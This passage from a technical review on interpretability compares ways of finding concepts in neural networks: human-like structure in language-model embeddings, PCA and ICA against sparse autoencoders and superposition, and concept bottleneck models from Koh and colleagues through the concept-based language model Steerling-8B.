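Language models differ from people in almost the opposite way. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of the THINGS objects and had it produce the matching words, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Each prompt began with solved examples, and with 24 of them the model produced the exact word 89% of the time. They represented each object by the embedding from which the model predicted the word.

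These embeddings predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices. Disagreement between people limited the achievable score to 67.7%, so the embeddings covered a little over half the distance from guessing to that limit. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 43.5%. The model erred most often when people seemed to choose by colour or texture, which may be hard to learn from text alone.

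The embeddings did better on broad categories. Assigning each object to the category with the most similar average embedding matched people's answers for 91% of objects. Xu and colleagues also used the embeddings to predict people's ratings of objects on particular features, such as the speed of animals. The predictions had a correlation above 0.5 with the ratings for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature. These tests used whole embeddings, so they show that the embeddings contain human-like structure, but not that PCA or ICA would find it without labels.

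In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 openly available models through their answers instead of their embeddings. Using 128 objects from THINGS, they asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They then placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space for each model and measured how well it lined up with the space derived from people. Models with extra training to follow instructions matched people better, and this training was the strongest predictor of a match. The result may not reflect a difference in concepts, because models without such training may just be worse at answering the questions.

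A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it matched people's judgements. GPT-5.4 matched them less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests, and FastText did surprisingly well. The match was closer for furniture and containers than for animals and food.

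## What a few dimensions miss: comparison with sparse autoencoders

PCA and ICA return at most one component per embedding dimension, so a layer with 768 activations gives at most 768 components. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network can store many more concepts than that along overlapping directions, so PCA and ICA can't give every concept its own component. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely to find those directions.

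### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has only two entries, but the network has learned the three concepts "striped", "furry" and "red". Their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and an input's embedding is the sum of the directions of the concepts it contains. The last three columns of the table show the embedding's dot product with each direction.

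| Concepts present | Embedding | Striped | Furry | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Striped and furry | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Furry and red | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.25 on each direction is enough to tell which concepts are present in any input with at most two of the three. If an input has all three, the directions cancel and it looks as if it had none. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning each input contains few of them.

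PCA can return only two components here. If each concept occurs alone and equally often, the variance is the same in every direction, so the choice of components is arbitrary. Suppose they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Striped inputs can be identified by their high scores on (1, 0). Furry inputs score 0.87 on (0, 1) and red ones score −0.87, so a threshold near each end recovers both groups. But an input that is both furry and red scores 0 on (0, 1) and is counted as neither. Two components have only four ends, so this method could not give each of five concepts its own end.

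Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles, much as PCA would, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, along overlapping directions. Purely linear versions stored only as many features as they had dimensions, however rare the features were. The nonlinear network could store more because its final step replaced negative values with zero, which filtered out small amounts of interference from other features.

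In the simplest case, two concepts share one axis and push the embedding in opposite directions. A positive value then indicates the first concept and a negative value the second, unless both are present. This reading becomes almost exact as the concepts become rarer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that any linear formula still leaves at least half of the variance of each concept unexplained. Reading the sign is nonlinear, and so is applying a threshold, which can therefore separate overlapping concepts once someone has found their directions. PCA and ICA fall short because they return too few directions.

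How much superposition occurs in large networks is less certain. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports adding a vision transformer's embeddings of an elephant and of a pink ball. The sum was close to the embedding of a picture containing both, and the same kind of test worked on ten further examples. This supports the idea that embeddings of concepts add, but it doesn't show that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

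PCA can miss rare concepts even without superposition, because it keeps the directions with the most variance. A concept that adds 1 to a score when present contributes a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that contain it. This is 0.25 for a concept in half of the inputs and 0.0099 for a concept in 1% of them, so the common concept contributes about 25 times as much variance.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

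Researchers call the components of a sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder processes an embedding e in three steps:

1. The encoder calculates a score for every feature by multiplying e by a table of weights W and adding offsets b.
2. A sparsity rule S sets most of the scores to zero, which gives z = S(We + b).
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction ê = Dz + c. The columns of D are the directions and c is another offset.

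Training adjusts W, D and the offsets to minimize the squared difference between e and ê. The TopK version of the sparsity rule keeps a fixed number of the highest scores for each input. An older version replaces negative scores with zero and adds a penalty on the sum of the scores during training.

The decoder resembles ICA's model, e = Dz, but D can have more columns than e has entries, and the method requires most of z to be zero instead of requiring the scores to be independent.

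In the three-concept example, W and D can both contain the three concept directions, with offsets of zero. A striped input gets scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative scores to zero gives (1, 0, 0), which reconstructs the embedding exactly. An input that is both striped and furry ends up with (0.5, 0.5, 0) after the same step. The right features are active, but the reconstruction is half as long as the original embedding.

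Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders with four times as many features as the embedding had entries. For GPT-2, they used 3,072 features for 768 entries, with 64 active on each token. The analyst has to choose both the total number of features and the number active on each token. Some features may stop activating during training, so many versions include an extra loss term to reactivate them.

### Features that change between runs

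Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder starts from random directions and can learn a different set each time it is trained. Delisle and Tan cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of the features found in Llama-3-8B recurred in a second run on the same data. A feature counted as recurring if the cosine between its direction and one from the other run was at least 0.7.

The features that seemed most important were often the least stable. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan traced this instability to massive activations, which put almost all the variance on the first principal component. The autoencoder can build that component from many combinations of partly aligned features, and each run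 finds a different combination.

Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the scores also had stable top features, even without this step. However, the share of all TopK autoencoder features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. An analyst should therefore train at least two autoencoders before treating a feature as a finding about the network.

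### Reconstruction with the same number of scores

Delisle and Tan also compared how well PCA and a TopK autoencoder reconstruct embeddings from 64 scores per token. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 components for every token, while adaptive PCA chooses the 64 components with the largest scores in absolute value for each token. The table shows the share of variance left unexplained, excluding the first principal component.

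| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Excluding the first component matters because, with it included, the Qwen autoencoder seems to explain 99.96% of the variance even though it misses about a third of the variance in the other components.

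In GPT-2, choosing components separately for each token closes a little under half of the gap between fixed PCA and the autoencoder. The rest of the gap is due to the autoencoder's larger set of directions, which are fitted so that each token uses only a few. Sixty-four fixed directions are too few to describe what varies between tokens of ordinary text. But a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are concepts, and even the autoencoders leave a substantial part of the variance unexplained.

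### Finding labelled concepts

*The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) tests another way to get more directions than an embedding has entries. The method pairs inputs at random, subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair, groups the differences with k-means, and uses the centre of each group as a direction. If many pairs differ in the same concept, their differences are similar and end up in the same group. Unlike the paired prompts described earlier, this method requires no labels.

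Some differences gave directions on which most inputs scored near zero and a few scored very high. These differences produced many near-duplicate groups, so the researchers gave them less weight. The method's name refers to the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who argued that concepts arise from differences.

Cornet and colleagues evaluated the components on 874 labelled attributes in images, text and audio. For each attribute, they trained a probe on one component at a time and recorded the lowest loss, a measure of prediction error. Their method had the lowest loss of all the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks, with an average rank of 1.65. The best sparse autoencoder, a TopK version, averaged 2.65, and ICA came last at 6.85.

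This comparison is unfair to ICA, which was limited to 768 components while the other methods had 6,144. The comparison uses the best component for each attribute, so having eight times as many gives the other methods more chances to find a match, including by luck. Cornet and colleagues acknowledge that increasing the number of components further could bias the evaluation. On one task, their method needed only about 2,000 components to beat the others, but that is still far more than 768. Even with fewer components, ICA tied with the TopK autoencoder on ImageNet classes in the image network CLIP.

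Some of the ranks also reflect tiny differences in loss. In telling positive from negative film reviews using the language model DeBERTa, every unsupervised method had a loss between 0.683 and 0.694. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 when the two classes are equally common, so none of the methods had found a useful component for sentiment.

The result is still informative about autoencoders, because clustering differences beat them without enforcing sparsity or reconstructing embeddings. Clustering alone doesn't explain the method's success, since clustering the embeddings themselves gave a loss of 0.118 on named entities in DeBERTa, compared with 0.067 for clustering differences. The directions found by clustering differences were also fairly stable between runs, usually more stable than the TopK autoencoder's and much more stable than ICA's.

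### Properties that PCA combines

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two properties that share a principal component. The paper studies a network trained on recordings from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light produced by neutrino interactions. Some light pulses are flagged "auxiliary", meaning they are more likely to be noise. PCA's tenth component combined clean and auxiliary activity, while the sparse autoencoder had separate features for bright, clean events and for events dominated by auxiliary pulses.

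If the two kinds of event lie at opposite ends of the component, a threshold at each end might recover both, as with the furry and red inputs. The autoencoder's separation was also incomplete, because its "clean" feature responded to brightness too. The separation was only partly reproducible, since a similar bright-clean feature appeared in all four training runs and passed the researchers' checks in three, but the auxiliary feature passed in only one.

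Those checks included new data and comparisons between events matched on properties such as total light. Most of the 1,024 features did not correspond to any concept the researchers tested. Linear probes could also predict quantities that no single feature captured, such as the size of the network's error in a neutrino's direction. The part of the network that estimates the direction hardly used the bright-clean feature. Removing that feature changed the error by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing an unrelated one.

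Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied networks that summarise a year of satellite images for every 10-metre square of land. They tested each raw embedding entry, principal component and autoencoder feature against 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. For the AlphaEarth model, a typical entry matched 12 groups and a typical principal component matched 9, while 88% of the autoencoder's features matched at most one.

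That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 80% of the features matched no group and only 8% matched exactly one. Benson and colleagues also trained an autoencoder whose decoder directions stayed random, and 89% of its features matched at most one group. A feature that is zero on nearly all pixels can't match many broad categories, whatever its direction. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. So the count of matches reflects sparsity and isn't evidence that the autoencoder has learned meaningful directions.

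Learning the directions did improve reconstruction. With 16 active features, the trained autoencoder left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, compared with 22% for random directions and 30% for the first 16 principal components.

A component can also be specific to a concept without detecting it well. For each concept group, Benson and colleagues selected the most specific component that matched it, then measured how well it separated the group from other pixels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the selected raw entries averaged 0.84 and the autoencoder's features averaged 0.75. An analyst who wants one map of all cropland may do better with a dense direction, even if it also responds to other things.

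Part of the reason is that an autoencoder can split a category across several features. Three features responded mainly to woody vegetation, each in a different part of the world. For one of them, 80% of the 2,000 image patches on which it was most active were in tropical rainforest climates. Another was most active in cold northern regions. These features could represent useful subtypes of woodland, but random divisions of forest into compact regions matched the climate and biome maps about as well as the features did. Field data would be needed to determine whether the features separate kinds of vegetation or only places.

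### Which components people and programs find coherent

Sparse components have done well in tests of how easily people can interpret them. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues in which people tried to pick out the word that didn't belong in a group. They were right 46% of the time with groups from SVD and 92% of the time with groups from a sparse, non-negative method. That method is closer to NMF than to a modern autoencoder, so an autoencoder isn't necessary to get components that are easier to interpret than PCA's.

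K-means has also beaten an autoencoder. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used the centres of k-means clusters as directions in an early, 256-neuron layer of an image network. A program rated each direction by how similar its five highest-scoring images looked. K-means averaged −0.0159 and the best autoencoder −0.0188, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. K-means also beat single neurons, PCA, ICA and NMF. It did about the same with 128, 256 or 512 directions, so its advantage did not come from having more directions than neurons.

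The measure may favour k-means, which itself groups inputs with similar embeddings. The measure agreed reasonably well with people's judgements only in early layers, where similar colours and textures matter a lot. The autoencoder was also an early, simple design. K-means directions scored higher than single neurons even in untrained networks, so a higher score doesn't prove that a direction reflects something the network learned.

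### When a low-dimensional method is enough

PCA or ICA is often enough when the inputs differ in only a few ways, as with photographs of a single class or texts written to vary in known respects. A small set of components can also give a good overview of the broadest distinctions in a varied collection. A probe is better than any of these methods for detecting a single concept for which labels exist.

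The amount of data also matters. Delisle and Tan trained their autoencoders on five million tokens, and the neutrino study used about 750,000 events. With a few thousand inputs, an analyst can fit PCA and check its stability on random halves of the data, but an autoencoder with thousands of features would have very few examples of each rare feature.

A low-dimensional method is not enough to inventory the concepts a large language model represents, or to search for rare and unforeseen ones. PCA may leave out such a concept or mix it with others, so failing to find it among 50 components is only weak evidence that the network hasn't learned it. A sparse autoencoder is more likely to find the concept, but it can also miss it. In the neutrino network, the autoencoder trained on the last layer had no valid feature for depth in the detector, while one trained on the second layer had a feature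 that identified depth almost perfectly.

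## How recovered categories compare with models trained on concepts

All the methods described so far look for concepts in a network that has already been trained. If training never gave the network a clear direction for "bone spur", these methods cannot find one. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because it learns named concepts during training. But someone has to choose and label the concepts in advance, and the model may lose accuracy because it can use only the information in those concepts.

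### Training a concept bottleneck

The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts concepts, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues built such models from ordinary image networks by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a penalty for any difference between a neuron's output and its concept's label.

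The researchers tested this on two tasks. The first was to predict an arthritis grade from a knee X-ray, using 36,369 X-rays and ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify a bird's species from a photograph, using 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers gave all birds of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. Every training example needs a value for every concept, but the trained model needs only the image.

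Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

1. In independent training, the first part learns to predict the concept labels, and the second learns to predict the answer from the true labels.
2. In sequential training, the first part learns as before, but the second learns from the first part's predictions.
3. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. With a small λ, the network can distort the concepts to improve the answer. At λ = 0 it is an ordinary network.

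An exaggerated example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the arthritis grade always equals the narrowing of the joint, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the first part always reports half the true narrowing. With independent training, the second part learns to copy the number it receives, so it grades the worst knees 1.5 instead of 3. With sequential training, it learns to double that number, so the grade is right. But if a radiologist corrects the narrowing from 1.5 to 3, the independent model gives the right grade of 3, while the sequential model gives 6.

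### Correcting a concept

Researchers call such a correction an intervention. A person replaces a predicted concept with its true value, and the second part of the model recalculates the answer. A person can also change a concept to test, for example, whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if there were no bone spur.

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true values from the labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the root mean squared error of the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but it was better than them once all ten concepts were correct. For birds, the simulated expert corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several such groups to produce a large gain.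 The simulated expert never made a mistake, so real experts would probably help less.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that correcting a model's concepts will help. In one joint model with a small λ, the concepts had drifted from their labels, and correcting them slightly increased the error. Replacing the second part of the X-ray models with a linear function left accuracy before correction similar but made corrections less helpful, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain.

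An ordinary network has no "striped" neuron to overwrite, so an analyst has to edit the embedding. The earlier network embeds an input as c₁(1, 0) + c₂(0.6, 0.8), where c₁ is "striped" and c₂ is "animal". A plain horse has the embedding (−0.4, 0.8), and the best probe for stripes is (1, −0.75). Moving the embedding along the probe's direction until the stripe score rises from −1 to 1 takes it to (0.88, −0.16), but this also lowers the animal score from 1 to −0.2. Adding (2, 0) instead would change only the stripes. The direction used to read a concept from an embedding can therefore differ from the direction needed to edit it, just as the unmixing and mixing maps differ in ICA.

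Koh and colleagues regarded this as an important limitation of post-hoc methods, but it now looks less serious. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) describe a way to intervene on pretrained networks using only a small set of inputs with concept labels. They also fine-tuned networks to respond better to corrections, and on chest X-rays these networks responded better than concept bottleneck models did. However, fine-tuning changes the network, so it produces a correctable model rather than an explanation of the original one.

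### Recovering known concepts

Koh and colleagues also tested whether probes could recover the same concepts from a network trained only to predict the answer.

| Measure | Trained bottleneck | Probe on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays: average correlation with the true concepts | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Birds: average F1 score | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Birds: share of attributes predicted wrongly | 3% | 9% |

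(A footnote in the same paper gives the bottlenecks' correlation on X-rays as at least 0.87, which would make the gap wider.)

The bottleneck had a large advantage because the concept labels shaped the whole network, while the probe was limited to a direction in fixed embeddings. The comparison is still relevant to PCA and ICA, because a thresholded component can't separate a concept better than the best possible linear probe on the same embeddings. If the probes separate a concept poorly, the unsupervised methods will too.

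These results are from 2020 and cover networks fine-tuned for a single task. A network that only has to grade arthritis can discard anything it doesn't need for the grade. Networks pretrained on far more varied data may keep more concepts in a form that a probe can read. Later comparisons have focused on how accurately models predict the answer, so they don't show whether the gap in concept accuracy has closed.

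### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

In the original study, the cost depended on the task.

| Model | Knee X-rays: error in grade | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. The sequential model also matched the ordinary network when trained on about a quarter as many X-rays. On birds, the independent and sequential models were clearly less accurate than the ordinary network, and the joint model closed most of that gap.

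Concepts can also partly protect a model from misleading correlations. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the concept bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species and so appeared against many backgrounds, which made it harder for the bottleneck models to rely on the background.

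With stronger pretrained networks, a concept bottleneck often lowers accuracy only slightly, but the loss has not disappeared. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares four large image networks with and without a bottleneck. On ImageNet, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in all four. On bird images, the loss ranged from 1.5 to 5.9 points, while on texture images, the networks were sometimes more accurate with the bottleneck.

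*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four other bottleneck methods. A linear classifier that skips the concepts identified 84.4% of birds correctly, against 73.4 to 82.0% for the bottlenecks. On photographs of food, the best bottleneck matched the classifier at 93.1%, and on faces the best bottleneck scored 42.4% against the classifier's 39.1%. The bottlenecks also differed widely from one another, with one reaching 81.0% and another 19.8% on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds.

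High accuracy doesn't prove that the concepts matter, though. If both parts of the model are linear, they combine into a single linear function of the embedding. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that such a model can become an ordinary linear classifier, whose accuracy hardly depends on which concepts are listed. It proposes adding a nonlinear step before the concepts. This step lowers accuracy, but training the bottleneck to reproduce the linear classifier's predictions recovers some of the loss.

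### Giving each concept a vector

A short list of concepts may not contain enough information to determine the answer. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so they can't distinguish 256 classes. Adding unlabelled neurons to the bottleneck lets it carry more information, but the model can then rely on those neurons and respond less when someone corrects a concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For one concept, the model works as follows:

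1. Two small layers turn the network's embedding into two vectors, c⁺ for the concept being present and c⁻ for it being absent.
2. A scoring function uses both vectors to calculate the probability p that the concept is present.
3. The model mixes the vectors as pc⁺ + (1 − p)c⁻.
4. A final layer predicts the answer from the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

Suppose that for "striped" in one photograph, c⁺ is (3, 1), c⁻ is (0, 2) and p is 0.1. The mixture is (0.3, 1.9). If a person sees stripes and sets p to 1, the mixture becomes (3, 1). The final layer then recalculates the answer. During training, the model randomly replaces some of its probabilities with the true values so that it learns to use corrections.

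Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the model on faces with this mismatch of six concepts and 256 classes, as well as on birds and artificial data. They report that it was at least as accurate as ordinary networks and gained more from corrections than standard bottlenecks did.

The extra capacity makes the concepts harder to interpret. The vector c⁺ depends on the photograph, so it can convey the width of the stripes or something unrelated to them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that a linear classifier using the vectors came within two percentage points of the model's accuracy on birds. Classifiers that used only the concept scores fell short of the model's accuracy, so the scores don't fully explain its answers.

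The vectors can also miss simple relationships between concepts. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) used handwritten digits in which each digit always appeared in one particular colour, so the vector for "2" should be closest to the one for its colour. This held for 87% of concepts in concept embedding models, with large differences between runs, and for 100% of TCAV directions extracted from an ordinary network. On birds and simple shapes, both methods gave noticeably different relationships from one training run to the next. Neither training on concept labels nor searching for directions afterwards therefore guarantees stable directions.

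### Learning the concepts without labels

Most of the work in building a concept bottleneck model is labelling. Judging 112 attributes in each of 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million labels. If all birds of a species share their attributes, an expert could instead fill in a table of 22,400 entries, but few subjects have classes this uniform. TCAV needed as few as 30 example pictures per concept, and PCA needs none until someone names the components. A fixed list of concepts also keeps researchers from discovering unexpected influences, such as a bird classifier's reliance on the background.

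De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, try to combine the two approaches. Their Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) predicts through concepts that it discovers itself. A frozen pretrained network computes an embedding, and a small network for each concept turns this into a vector. The dot product of that vector with a learned prototype gives the probability that the concept is present, and the model draws a yes or no from that probability. Each concept that is present then raises or lowers each class's score by an amount that depends on the concept's vector.

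The model is trained to reconstruct the image from the concepts, predict the class, and keep each concept active in a chosen share of images, such as 20%. This share applies to the average over a batch, because if it applied to each image separately, every concept would tend towards a 20% probability for every image, and none would clearly separate the images. The yes-or-no decision is thus part of the training, so no one has to choose a threshold afterwards.

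LCBM's accuracy was generally within 1 to 2 percentage points of an ordinary network's, even with only 30 concepts for 200 classes. De Santis and colleagues then matched its concepts one-to-one with human labels, and the table gives the average F1 scores. The label-free bottleneck gets its concepts from pretrained language and image models, while SENN (a self-explaining neural network), like LCBM, learns them without labels.

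| Images | LCBM | Label-free bottleneck | SENN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, odd or even | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Digits, addition | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Birds | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

LCBM found the individual digits even though it was trained only on labels for whether a number was odd or what two digits added up to. This is a clear success for unsupervised discovery, but digits are easy to tell apart and the images contain little else. On birds, LCBM scored 0.55, while the bottlenecks that Koh and colleagues trained with concept labels scored 0.92, though differences in the set-up make this only a rough comparison.

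In a study of 72 people, participants were up to 25 percentage points better at finding an intruder among LCBM's concepts than among those of BotCL, an earlier unsupervised model. All the methods compared were concept-based models. Testing ICA or NMF on the same frozen embeddings would be useful, since LCBM also leaves the original network unchanged.

LCBM's concepts are hard to correct because they have no names or true values. De Santis and colleagues therefore flipped them at random, and accuracy fell, which shows that the model's answers depend on its concepts. Before a doctor could correct a concept, someone would have to look at its top images and name it, as with a PCA component.

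### Whether discovered and labelled concepts agree

A supervised bottleneck can serve as a reference for unsupervised methods. Each of its concepts has a direction, given by the weights that calculate the concept's score. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* measures how well a sparse autoencoder's features account for these directions, in three main ways:

- Coverage is the share of the concept directions' squared length that can be rebuilt by adding a few feature directions, without subtracting any.
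- Predictability is the share of the variance in the bottleneck's concept scores that a linear function of all the feature scores explains.
- Alignment measures how closely single features match single concepts, both in direction and in the inputs that activate them.

Features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) fully cover a concept along (1, 1), although the concept's cosine similarity with either is only 0.71. High coverage therefore doesn't mean that any one feature matches the concept. The table compares trained autoencoders with random, untrained ones on embeddings from ResNet-50.

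| Measure | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | Birds, trained | Birds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Predictability | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Alignment | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Coverage is misleading on its own, because random directions are spread across the space and their sums can produce almost any vector in it. Predictability is more useful, and on ImageNet the trained autoencoder scores well above random features. On birds, random features reach 0.85, so most of the autoencoder's 0.96 may only show that thousands of numbers calculated from an embedding preserve much of its content.

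Alignment is low throughout. Features for things missing from the bottleneck's list lower the average, so the autoencoder may still contain a few good matches. But the pattern suggests that human concepts are usually spread over several features. An analyst who thresholds one feature at a time would miss most of these concepts, even though the features together contain the information.

Disagreement can also mean that the human list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and tracks the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. If the traveller goes underground, both distances shrink, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

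The test uses two known concepts and one unlabelled direction, such as an autoencoder feature. Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.6, and depth has a similarity of −0.5 with each. The product (−0.5) × (−0.5) is positive, so depth moves both distances the same way, but the distances' similarity to each other is negative. Because the signs conflict, the three are called "frustrated", and the size of the product, 0.25, measures how strongly. The similarity measure gives more weight to directions that affect a classifier's prediction, especially for inputs it is unsure about. Ordinary cosine similarity did not reliably detect the conflict.

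A missing concept can reduce a bottleneck's accuracy more if it tends to fall as a known concept rises. Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever a known and a hidden concept add up to more than zero. Both follow a normal distribution, and the part of the hidden concept that the known one can't predict has the same variance as the known one. The formula that Parisini and colleagues derive gives a best possible accuracy of 75% for a bottleneck that uses only the known concept, if the two concepts are unrelated. Accuracy rises to 81% if the hidden concept increases on average by half a unit for each unit of the known one, and drops to 65% if it decreases by half a unit. A model that uses both concepts would make no errors in any of these cases.

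In 600 artificial datasets, frustration lowered the bottlenecks' accuracy and distorted their concept scores. Ordinary classifiers did equally well whether the hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones or reinforced them. Parisini and colleagues also tested sarcasm detection on 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both increase with emotional intensity. Adding intensity to the bottleneck reduced the frustration between the two sentiment concepts. A test on photographs of gulls and terns gave a similar result.

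The evidence from real data is thin. The p-value was 0.0488 in both tests, computed from ten overlapping splits of the same data, which are not independent. The researchers also chose the missing concept themselves, and finding one that no one had suspected would be much stronger evidence.

### Building concepts into a language model

Most of these models are image classifiers with at most a few hundred concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, around more than 33,000 concepts. They argue that post-hoc methods look for a structure that nothing in ordinary training encourages. If the model has to make its predictions through concepts, the analyst knows where the concepts are and that the output depends on them.

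No one could label so much text by hand. The researchers extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into a list of concepts, and trained a program that labelled over a trillion tokens. They then placed a concept module just before the model's last layer. It replaces the embedding with a sum of three parts:

k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its strength, u is the same sum for concepts that the model learns without names, and ε is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so the score of every possible next token splits exactly into contributions from each concept and the remainder. If "goal" scores 5, for example, 3 might come from "football", 1 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. To strengthen or weaken a concept, a user adds or subtracts its vector.

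Steerling-8B's average score on standard tests was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept module makes up only 4% of its parameters. In smaller models trained for comparison, the concepts improved with scale. An automated judge rated how well the words each concept promotes fit its name, and Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5. These results are good evidence that a large language model can have a bottleneck and remain useful. The claim that the performance loss stays fixed as models grow is less certain, because it relies on curves fitted to small models. In the smallest ones, the concept module made up about 89% of all parameters, which probably exaggerates how fast the models improve with size.

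Much of the model also remains unexplained. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module accounts for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to a prediction, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. An analyst would have to name and check the unnamed concepts, as with components found by ICA. The exact split into contributions also covers only the last step, and the billions of parameters that decide whether "football" is present are as opaque as in any other model. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

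In the last third of pretraining, the named and unnamed concepts increasingly overlapped, and adding or subtracting concept vectors did not reliably steer a late version of the model. The researchers attribute the unreliable steering partly to the model never having been trained with such edits.

Training a model on concepts suits a developer who is about to build one for a well-understood task, such as grading X-rays. It doesn't help someone studying an existing network, because retraining it would produce a different network.

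## Building a classifier on recovered concepts

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model replaces only the final step of an existing network, without retraining the rest. The network still turns each input into an embedding. A concept projection then turns the embedding into one score per concept, and a new classifier predicts the answer from those scores alone.

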